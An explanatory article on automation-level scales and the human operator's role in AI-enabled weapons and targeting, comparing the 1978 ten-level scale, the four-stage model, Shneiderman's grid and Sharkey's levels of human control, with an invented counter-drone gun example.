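# Human-automation interaction scales and the role of the operator in AI-enabled weapons: from tool to partner

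## What a weapon operator does, and what the loop is

A weapon operator is the person who runs, supervises or can stop a weapon or targeting system while it is in use. The operator of an early gun spotted the target, aimed and fired. With many current weapons, a computer does part of the work. It may pick objects out of radar or camera data, recommend which of them to attack, or steer the weapon after launch, while the operator watches, approves or interrupts. Engineers have graded such divisions of labour since 1978, most often on a ten-level scale, and armed forces now use shorter versions of that scale to describe weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI).

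### The steps of an engagement

American forces split an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual shared by all the US services, gives the inputs and outputs of each step. The Pentagon revised the manual in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the newest one open to the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In an invented example, a surveillance drone flies over a road that an enemy uses to move rocket launchers.

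The find step is detecting something that might matter, such as a long vehicle that the drone's camera picks up under some trees. The vehicle is still an "emerging target". Staff can discard it, put it on a no-strike list, hand it to the slower process for planned attacks, keep looking, or go on to the next step. Software can do the initial sorting by scanning the video and marking vehicles of a certain shape.

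In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the object to determine what it is and exactly where it is. They seek positive identification, which means identifying the object from observed features such as its appearance, the signals it emits and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. They also estimate how long it will stay open to attack. A computer can merge the sensor data, compute the position and propose a label such as "launcher". Every later step relies on that label, so a wrong label affects them all.

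Tracking means keeping sensors on the vehicle as it moves. If the sensors lose it, staff have to repeat the fix and sometimes the find. Tracking is repetitive and fairly easy to automate.

The decision comes in the fourth step, which the manual calls "target". Operations staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. They estimate the harm to people and property nearby, identify a suitable weapon, and propose an option to someone with the authority to approve it. This can take a long time. A computer can shorten it by calculating and ranking the options, and it is technically possible to let the computer choose one too.

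Engaging means sending the order and carrying it out. Before firing, the manual requires a further check, combat identification, to determine whether the object has been identified accurately enough to support an attack. The check continues during the attack in case something changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the launcher. Many weapons guide themselves after launch. In the last step, assess, staff make an initial assessment of the damage and may order a second strike if the weapon clearly missed.

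The steps can overlap, and they can happen in the same place. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five by itself, with a much shorter round of approvals. A computer can perform any of the steps. Systems differ in how many steps the computer takes in a row before a person has to act, and in whether those steps include the decision in the fourth step.

### Supervisory control

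The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A driver who holds a steady speed reads the speedometer, compares the reading with the speed they want, moves the pedal, and reads the speedometer again. This repeated cycle is a control loop. Cruise control takes over the cycle, but the driver still chooses the speed, watches the road, and brakes when something goes wrong.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control. A person instructs a computer and receives information from it, and the computer operates the sensors and machinery. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer for people who design and command air defences, traces the idea to space flight. Radio signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed putting some of the control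 on board and leaving the rest with the people on the ground. The drawback is that the supervisor no longer sees or touches the process directly, and sees only what a computer displays of it.

Sheridan found that the tasks left to the human are much the same across very different systems. The operator plans, "teaches" the computer by setting its instructions, monitors it, intervenes when it drifts or fails, and learns from what happened. For a defensive weapon, this might mean deciding what to protect, entering what counts as a threat, watching the screen, halting a wrong engagement, and changing the settings afterwards. Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, where human and computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, from trading it, where one takes over from the other. Trading makes timing difficult because somebody has to notice when to take control back.

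Hawley and colleagues use a scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen to describe which work moves to the machine. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action, such as typing in a command. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a known situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do when no rule fits. In the primer, the computer takes most of the first kind and much of the second, and the third belongs to the operator alone. That division was reasonable in 2005, but it looks less secure now that the Pentagon, as NDTV reported, is building a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for commanders to use in battle management and targeting. Where the division still holds, the operator mainly handles situations that no rule covers.

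### In, on and out of the loop

In military use, the loop refers more loosely to the decision to use force, and the terms describe where a person stands in relation to that decision.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches, and each attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The time available to stop it, called the veto window, can be very short. With the human out of the loop, nobody plays any further part once the system is running.

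The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive governing such weapons. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

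The first category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without help after launch, because a person picked the target. It also covers weapons that attack a specific group of targets a person has selected, so one approval may cover several strikes. Being in the loop therefore depends on who chose the target and has little to do with who steers. Even when a weapon is "out of the loop", a person has decided to switch it on in a certain place and for a certain purpose. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is at the console but has lost track of what the machine is doing, so an operator can be on the loop in the military sense while being out of the loop in the psychological sense.

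### Advice and force

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator may still supervise it, so the term covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. Such a system does not need AI, and some definitions include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that these weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

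A decision support system is software that informs or recommends and does not itself apply force. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that such a system can point out relevant information, forecast events such as enemy movements, and recommend actions. They add that an autonomous weapon operates during a mission, whereas decision support may shape a target list long before anyone launches a weapon.

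Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct and the risk from a decision support system indirect. Suppose the software mislabels a timber lorry as a launcher. An autonomous weapon can attack the lorry at once, whereas a decision support system's label does harm only if somebody acts on it.

How much the extra step protects depends on what the person does with it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends, and they accept that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice. Speed makes passive approval more likely. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) describes commanders who have little time to check or challenge an output, and errors that compound when several such systems feed one decision.

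*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing American definitions. There is a good case for inspecting targeting software as strictly as weapons, but calling both weapon systems would hide the point at which a person can still refuse, and that point is very important to anyone studying operators.

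### What watching does to the operator

To refuse sensibly, an operator needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the case of the vehicle on the road, the operator would need to see it, understand that it is a launcher preparing to fire, and expect it to drive off within minutes. An operator can see the vehicle without understanding what it is doing or anticipating what it will do next.

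Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or without looking for other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Relying on a machine that is usually right becomes a bias only when the operator stops attending to signs that it is wrong. Operators can also rely on a machine too little. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their load.

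Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of what goes wrong when people monitor a system instead of operating it. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of others, including the hardest ones. The operator's main jobs are then to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

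Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Yet a takeover usually demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

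A lack of current information makes taking over even harder. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring may be the harder task, although it looks easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, using more information, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible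 task", since the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She recommended regular turns at manual control, simulator practice, alarms, and computers that decide at a pace and by methods the operator can follow. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

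Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and weapon crews differ from the plant crews it discusses. They face an enemy who is trying to deceive them, which probably makes monitoring harder, but they also have long stretches of peacetime in which to drill. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) put less faith in training than Bainbridge did. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* applies her sense of irony, a solution that makes its problem bigger, to her own field's standard remedies, including training.

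### Tool and partner

This builds on an old argument about how to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving each the tasks it does better. By 1963 another researcher, Jordan, was objecting that the comparison was mistaken and that people and machines should perform tasks together. Hawley and colleagues judge that Jordan's view was ahead of its time and had little immediate effect on design. Knee and Schryver, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later took a similar view of intelligent automation. They argued that if a system shares responsibility and control with the operator, designers should treat it as a member of the team, and matters such as trust and intentions become relevant.

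Here, a tool does what someone directs it to do, while a partner starts actions nobody has just ordered, so the operator has to coordinate with it. Human-machine teaming is the attempt to design for partners, so that people and machines depend on and adjust to one another. Calling a machine a partner does not imply that it has feelings or rights, or shift blame to it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

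The US targeting manual of April 2026, as NDTV reported, anticipates a shift from current systems "in which a human initiates actions" to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

A system's initiative is separate from its permission to fire. A fire-and-forget missile flies by itself but is still a tool, because it goes where someone sent it. A decision support system that cannot fire anything may act as a partner if it redirects sensors and proposes targets without being asked. Its operator is fully in the loop, but has to keep up with a system that has already chosen where to point the sensors.

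## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the four-stage model of 2000

The ten-level scale comes from a report on underwater work, not weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), written at an MIT laboratory, reviewed how people remotely control machines on the seabed to search for, recover and handle objects. These machines, called teleoperators, have sensors, motors and often a mechanical arm, and the person controlling them may be on a ship far above.

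The US Navy's Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible. Divers were reaching depths where their work was too dangerous. Teleoperators might have replaced them, but the machines were clumsy, their cameras worked badly in muddy water, and nobody could build a robot to do varied underwater jobs by itself. Sheridan's group wanted to add a modest amount of computing to teleoperators and leave planning and decisions to people. They expected computers to take over some human functions in time and make others more demanding, much as Bainbridge argued five years later.

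A student at the laboratory was building a system along these lines, called SUPERMAN. To program it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved a mechanical arm onto the nut and pressed a button to record the position. Other buttons added commands to grip, make a half turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the program repeated the turn. The operator could then run the whole sequence with one button, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. In SUPERMAN the person decides what to do and the computer does it, but the scale also covers cases in which the computer takes part in the decision.

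### The ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the wording that later authors usually cite. In paraphrase, with the human's part written out beside the computer's, it runs like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
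| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses one and carries it out |
| 4 | Recommends a single action | Follows the recommendation or does something else |
| 5 | Recommends an action and carries it out if the human approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out after a limited time unless the human vetoes it | Vetoes in time, or lets it happen |
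| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Finds out if the computer sends a report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the human carries out every action. From level 7 upwards, the human has no control over the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how the human learns about it. For weapons, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6.

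If nobody answers a recommendation, it lapses at level 5, but the computer carries it out at level 6. Operators fail to answer for ordinary reasons, such as a second alarm, a dropped radio link, a question from a colleague, or doubt about what is on the screen. At level 6, any of these permits an attack. In military terms, the change from level 5 to level 6 moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", although the computer's calculations may be exactly the same at both levels.

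How useful the veto is at level 6 depends on how long the operator has to use it, which the scale does not specify. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. A system with a two-minute window and a system with a two-second window are both at level 6. But the operator has to notice the message, understand it, make a judgement and press something. If that takes longer than the window, a system specified as level 6 is in practice at level 7.

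### What the familiar list lost

Besides its ten sentences, the original table listed the human's functions in one column and the computer's in another, with arrows showing what passed between them. The functions were small steps, such as requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the other party what had happened. At a low level, the human might request options from the computer, get them, select one and start it. At a higher level, the computer selected the option and the human approved it.

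Later versions reduced this to one sentence per level, nearly always with the computer as its subject. The short list shows how much the computer does, but readers have to guess what the human does in the meantime and what information the human needs to do it. That is a serious loss for anyone designing an operator's job. "Approves" looks like a small task in a list, but a diagram with arrows makes it obvious that the human must first receive something to approve.

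The short list also omits the scale's original scope. Sheridan and Verplank were grading one elementary decision, but people now apply their numbers to whole vehicles and weapons. The definition of level 1 changed too. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scheme as those where the human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The nut-removing program would therefore be at level 1, because the operator had made all the decisions. A fire-and-forget missile would also be at level 1 if a person had picked its target without help, however sophisticated its steering. The newer wording of level 1 allows no computer help, so the missile doesn't fit there, and it is hard to say where else on a single list it belongs.

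Sheridan does not seem to have meant the list to be so influential. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Sheridan as saying in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Four stages

The missile is hard to place on the ten-level scale because a computer can do much of the work of making a decision and none of the work of carrying it out, or the reverse. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by dividing a task into four stages and grading the automation of each separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

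The first stage is acquiring information, which includes pointing sensors, filtering what they pick up and highlighting some of it. The second is analysing that information by combining it into an assessment of the situation. The third is choosing an action, and the fourth is carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might flag an abnormal pulse, software might combine the pulse with other symptoms into a diagnosis, another program might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it. A hospital can automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

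The four stages also correspond roughly to the steps of an attack. Finding and tracking a target mostly involve acquiring information, fixing its location is mostly analysis, the "target" step is choosing an action, and engaging is carrying it out. But fixing also involves moving sensors, and the assessment after the attack starts the cycle again.

Once the stages are separated, a designer still has to choose a level of automation for each. Parasuraman and colleagues start with how a given level would affect the operator. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) lists four things to check: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency here means checking the machine less carefully because it has usually been right. The designer picks a provisional level for a stage, checks for problems in these four areas, and raises or lowers the level if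 needed.

The secondary criteria apply only after that. They include how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the new system can be integrated with others. An unreliable classifier that is acceptable in a photo archive might be unacceptable on a gun, even if its users had the same workload in both cases.

The 2000 paper presents this as an objective basis for deciding what to automate. It is better than automating whatever engineers know how to automate, the practice Bainbridge criticized. But the criteria can conflict. More automation in the analysis stage may reduce an overloaded operator's workload but also leave that operator with a poorer grasp of the situation. The model doesn't specify how to weigh these effects, so someone has to decide how much awareness to give up for a given reduction in workload.

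Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo soon applied the model to military command systems in which US Army operators supervise several uncrewed vehicles and occasionally need to take over manually. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but did not extend that advice to decision-making. An operator could therefore get a lot of help in seeing and understanding a battlefield and still decide what to do.

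### Endsley and Kaber's roles

A year before the four-stage model, Endsley and Kaber (1999) presented another ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which returned to stating what both the human and the machine do. They noted that designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. They were interested in the levels in between, which might keep the operator involved and so reduce the trouble people have when they need to take back control.

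Their scale has four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. At every level, each function belongs to the human, the computer or both. Under "decision support", the human and computer both generate options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. Under "rigid system", the computer alone generates the options, and the human can only choose among them. Under "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and implements, while the human shares the monitoring and intervenes if necessary. A project for NASA in 2000 applied the scheme to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner, setting out whether the pilot or the flight computer was responsible for each task.

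Both scales run from 1 to 10 and share some vocabulary, which causes confusion. Level 6 of Endsley and Kaber's scale is "blended decision making", where the computer selects an option and carries it out if the human consents. At level 6 of the 1978 scale, the computer acts without consent. A specification that requires "level 6" without naming the scale could therefore describe a weapon that waits for permission or one that does not. Endsley and Kaber also use some terms differently from other writers. Their "supervisory control" is a single level near the top of the scale, whereas Sheridan used the term for a family of arrangements. Their "decision support" includes a computer that implements the decision, which a decision support system in the military sense does not do.

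### A counter-drone gun

Suppose an army installs an automatic gun to protect a fuel depot from small attack drones. The gun is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Using the levels of the 1978 scale, its profile might be:

| Stage | What the gun's computer does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the sky with radar and cameras, drops anything that moves like a bird, and shows the dropped objects only on request | 8 |
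| Analysing it | Labels every remaining object as hostile, friendly or unknown, and displays the label with the evidence for it | 7 |
| Choosing an action | Recommends shooting at a particular object and waits for approval | 5 |
| Carrying it out | Aims, fires a burst and reports the result | 7 |

The ten level descriptions fit the decision stage best, so the numbers for the other stages are approximate. The profile is still much more informative than a single number. The label "level 7 gun" would fit half of the profile but misdescribe the part that matters most in law and ethics.

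With the decision stage at level 5, the operator's job is to answer requests. A box appears around an object on the screen, with the label "hostile" and a recommendation to fire. The operator looks at the camera picture, checks whether any friendly drones are due back, and approves or refuses. If the operator is slow, an attacking drone may hit the depot.

Now the army changes only the decision stage, setting it to level 6 with a veto window of ten seconds. The gun will now fire unless the operator finds a reason to stop it within that time. If the operator leaves the console for a minute, the gun is unsupervised, whereas before the change the depot would have been undefended. The label from the analysis stage also matters more, because the gun may act on it before anyone has looked at it. Much of the operator's useful work moves to the hours before an attack, when the operator can enter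 the flight times of friendly drones, mark out parts of the sky where the gun must not fire, and decide when to arm it.

Some invented figures show what the army gains and loses. Suppose the gun recommends firing 100 times, at 95 attacking drones and 5 friendly ones that it has mislabelled. The operator judges 80 of the recommendations in time, all correctly. If the 20 left unanswered are a fair sample, 19 concern attackers and 1 concerns a friendly drone.

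At level 5, the gun shoots down 76 attackers, 19 get through, and no friendly drone is lost. At level 6, it engages all 95 attackers and also shoots down 1 friendly drone. For a fuel depot, losing one friendly drone to engage 19 more attackers looks worthwhile. The whole difference comes from recommendations that the operator fails to answer in time. If *q* is the share of recommendations left unanswered, moving from level 5 to level 6 changes exactly that share from "don't fire" to "fire" and doesn't affect the rest.

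The trade-off would be worse near a base that flies its own drones, even though the gun's profile would be the same. The 100 recommendations there might concern 50 attackers and 50 friendly aircraft. The 20 unanswered ones would then lead to the loss of about 10 friendly drones, or 10 crewed aircraft if the labelling were bad enough.

The arithmetic also assumes that the operator works equally hard in both arrangements, which is doubtful. An operator who knows that the gun will fire anyway may look less carefully. If *q* rose from 20 to 50 per cent in the first example, the expected loss would be two or three friendly drones instead of one. A busier raid would also raise *q*, because an operator with six objects to check cannot spend the full ten seconds on each. The four-stage model's criteria include workload and complacency, so designers who use it would consider both problems, but only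 trials with real operators could measure *q*.

### Degree of automation

Researchers say that the gun with its decision stage at level 6 has a higher "degree of automation" than the same gun at level 5. They rank systems by this degree to test, for example, whether operators who have had more automation do worse when it fails.

The ranking assumes that, other things being equal, a higher level within a stage counts as more automation, and so does automation of a later stage. So a computer that recommends a target has a higher degree of automation than one that only helps to recognise it, if both give the same amount of help. A system with higher levels at more of the stages therefore also ranks higher. In most real comparisons, the later-stage system automates the earlier stages as well, and the ranking is uncontroversial.

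The two assumptions conflict when one weapon has the higher level of automation but another has more automation at the later stage. For example, the depot might be choosing between two guns. Gun A has analysis at level 9 and the choice of action at level 2, so it does nearly all of the interpreting and then lists every possible action for the operator. Gun B has analysis at level 4 and the choice of action at level 5. It suggests labels that the operator may reject, but once a label stands, it recommends a shot and fires on approval.

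Adding up the levels gives 11 for Gun A and 9 for Gun B, but these sums are meaningless because the numbers only put the levels in order. Nobody has shown that the distance between levels 4 and 5 equals the distance between levels 8 and 9. An engineer who thought that the computer's share of a decision jumps at level 5 could renumber that level as 8 and the next three as 8.25, 8.5 and 8.75, leaving the other levels unchanged. The order would stay the same, but Gun B would now score 12 against 11 for Gun A. Ranking the two guns would require measuring how much automation of analysis is worth a given amount of automation of choice, and there is no accepted way to do that.

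A buyer can still compare the guns by their specific risks. Gun A's operator may poorly understand why an object is labelled "hostile", and Gun B's operator may give quick approvals while busy correcting labels. Calling one gun "more automated" would not help the buyer choose between them.

Some researchers also doubt that the ranking, even where it is valid, predicts how people behave outside a laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, one of the makers of the 1999 scale, agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex systems well, because the results depend on more than how humans process information. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. An air defence crew, with its shifts, ranks, radio traffic and orders from above, is a complex system in this sense. Some critics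 want designers to drop levels altogether and plan for how people and machines depend on each other.

### Shneiderman's second dimension

Shneiderman objects to the more basic idea that a system must lie somewhere on a line from human control to computer automation, where every gain for the computer is a loss for the human. Shneiderman considers this a false choice that has misled designers for decades and also affects the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. The four stages refine the scale but don't solve this problem, because they still imply that full automation is the goal.

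His alternative is a grid, with automation on one axis and human control on the other. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the user previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can tap the screen to move the focus. A mousetrap is low on both. A piano has high human control and little automation, while airbags and pacemakers have high automation and little human control because they must act before anyone could intervene.

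Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control by the patient. A pump that reads body sensors is more automated, but it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control but needs a lock to prevent an overdose. The design Shneiderman considers best combines the trigger and the sensors, calculates a safe dose for each patient, explains its limits, and reports to a hospital centre that monitors hundreds of pumps. It has more automation than the pump with only a trigger, and the patient keeps control.

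On the grid, Shneiderman puts defensive weapon systems with the airbags, as cases with no time for human control, and says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He puts land mines with the mousetraps. The grid's two axes describe a mine better than the 1978 scale does. On that scale it would have to be at level 10, beside the most sophisticated autonomous weapon anyone could build, because it goes off without regard to any human. The grid instead classes it as a crude device over which nobody has much control.

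Defenders of the levels can fairly reply that the 1978 scale grades a single decision, and that for a single decision, such as whether to fire, the trade-off is real. Either the gun needs the operator's approval before this shot or it doesn't, and no interface can make both true. The phone camera avoids the trade-off because the computer focuses and the human chooses when to take the picture. The four-stage model already allows this division of work, with high automation in some stages and low automation in others. Shneiderman also concedes, in discussing defensive weapons, that human control has to shrink when time is short.

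Levels are also useful for comparing designs. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and machinery, treats each level as a design variant defined by the actions open to the automation, so that engineers can compare the variants within one formal framework. Using levels this way does not require believing that the highest is best. The grid is not yet as precise. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so two engineers could place the same gun at different points on the grid and have no way to settle the disagreement.

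Still, the objection holds for a weapon as a whole. Suppose two counter-drone guns both have the decision stage at level 6 and a ten-second window for a veto. The first has only a veto button. On the second, the operator can also draw no-fire zones on a map, limit the gun to one type of drone, see why an object has been labelled hostile, and switch the decision stage back to 5 when friendly aircraft are nearby. The second gun gives its operator far more control at the same level. A commander can learn from the level whether a shot needs approval, but has to look at the controls to find out what the operator can do about the other shots that day. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a related conclusion in 2012. Shneiderman reports that it found levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning what to develop.

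## Military scales that match autonomy to a human role

Ten levels are a lot to remember in a cockpit or at a gun console, and armed forces have mostly used shorter scales. Around 2000, British researchers were developing an electronic assistant that could take over tasks from a fast-jet pilot, and perhaps the whole aircraft if the pilot blacked out. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 conference paper, Taylor, Brown and Dickson reported that it had been hard to convince people that the system needed to override the pilot. They wanted a few simple levels, short of full automation, that a pilot could easily understand and control. According to roboticlab.eu's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, one short scale for pilots, PACT, runs from 0 (full pilot authority) to 5 (full system autonomy).

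The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* used four levels of autonomy. In a "human operated" system, a person makes every decision. A "human delegated" vehicle performs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on. In a "human supervised" system, both the person and the machine can start actions, but the machine must stay within its current tasks. A "fully autonomous" system receives goals from people and works out the tasks itself. A person could still step in during an emergency, though perhaps only after a long delay.

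The roadmap focused mainly on staffing. The Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 patrols of uncrewed aircraft flying around the clock, and the department hoped that autonomy would reduce that burden. The roadmap's four levels therefore describe how much work the machine takes over from the crew, but do not specify whether a weapon needs approval before it fires. The hypothetical gun at the fuel depot could count as "human supervised" whether it waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects.

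### Fitting the loop terms to the ten levels

The three loop terms do make that distinction. On the 1978 scale, "in the loop" covers levels 1 to 5, "on the loop" roughly levels 6 and 7, and "out of the loop" levels 8 to 10. But nobody designed the terms and levels to match, and in several places they correspond only loosely.

At level 1, the computer takes no part in the decision, so it is odd to describe the human as "in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes the American general Terrence O'Shaughnessy telling a Senate committee in 2020 that in some systems "the human is the loop". O'Shaughnessy wanted to move to humans on the loop so that decisions would be fast enough.

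Level 7 is harder to place. The computer acts and then tells the human, who cannot stop that shot. If the weapon is firing at a stream of targets, however, an operator told of the first shot may be able to prevent the second. The operator is then out of the loop for each shot but on the loop for the engagement as a whole.

The boundary between levels 7 and 8 is also doubtful because those levels differ in what the computer reports, whereas the loop terms concern the operator's power to stop it. A weapon that reported every shot but had no off switch would be at level 7, yet nobody could sensibly describe its operator as on the loop. A weapon that reported only on request would be at level 8 even if it had a switch that halted it at once.

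In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) ask whether a human really controls a weapon if its operator has very little time to override its choice of target. DiNapoli notes Human Rights Watch's argument that a weapon with such limited supervision belongs in the "out of the loop" category.

People can also disagree about which decision the loop contains. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that steers itself to the target after a pilot releases it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the choice of a course to the target.

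### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rebuilt the scale to judge which kinds of control over weapons allow people to comply with the law of war. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) reduced it to five levels. The table adds approximate matches to the 1978 levels and the loop terms.

| Sharkey's level | Who does what | 1978 level | Loop term | Sharkey's verdict |
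|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | In | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | 2–3 | In | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | 4–5 | In | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | 6 | On | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | 7–10 | Mostly out | Unacceptable |

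The numbers are easy to confuse because a "level 5" gun waits for approval on the 1978 scale but attacks without any human involvement on Sharkey's.

At level 1, the commander or operator has to understand the target area at the time of the attack and notice anything that has changed since the attack was planned. They need enough time to consider what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and whom it might harm by accident, and they need a way to call it off quickly. Sharkey makes these the conditions for meaningful human control of any weapon.

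At level 2, the operator has to give the same thought to the targets on the list. Sharkey warns against ranking them, because a hurried operator will tend to choose the one at the top. At level 3, the operator has to look for reasons to refuse a target that the computer has already chosen, and Sharkey doubts that people do this reliably. At level 4, the operator has to find such a reason before time runs out. Sharkey argues that this undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead by default. At level 5, the operator has nothing to do.

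The argument relies on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. People who reason automatically settle on one interpretation and don't look for missing evidence. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle seems to be a hostile fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. Time pressure makes it harder for people to correct their first impression through deliberate reasoning.

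This is a good reason to worry about hurried approvals, but it does not justify a firm line between levels 2 and 3. An operator with ten minutes to examine one proposed target can deliberate more than an operator with ten seconds to pick from a list. For level 3, Sharkey cites an experiment in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. That danger is real, but it doesn't mean that every approval procedure must fail.

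Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, keep the five levels with small changes but let the required level depend on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Levels 1 and 2 are their default. They would allow level 3 for attacks on objectives that people have already identified and mapped, since the real decision came earlier, and for some attacks in places where a human has confirmed there are no civilians. They think level 4 might be acceptable for defending places or vehicles with people in them, and mention the American Phalanx and Israeli Iron Dome systems. They rule out level 5.

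Sharkey would reject the depot gun at both settings. Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept the veto setting if people work at the depot, but they would want more human control if the gun's decisions came from machine learning, which makes its behaviour less predictable. Their approach seems better suited to this gun, which shoots at uncrewed drones. However, the gun could still endanger friendly crewed aircraft, and a rule based only on what the gun defends would not account for that danger.

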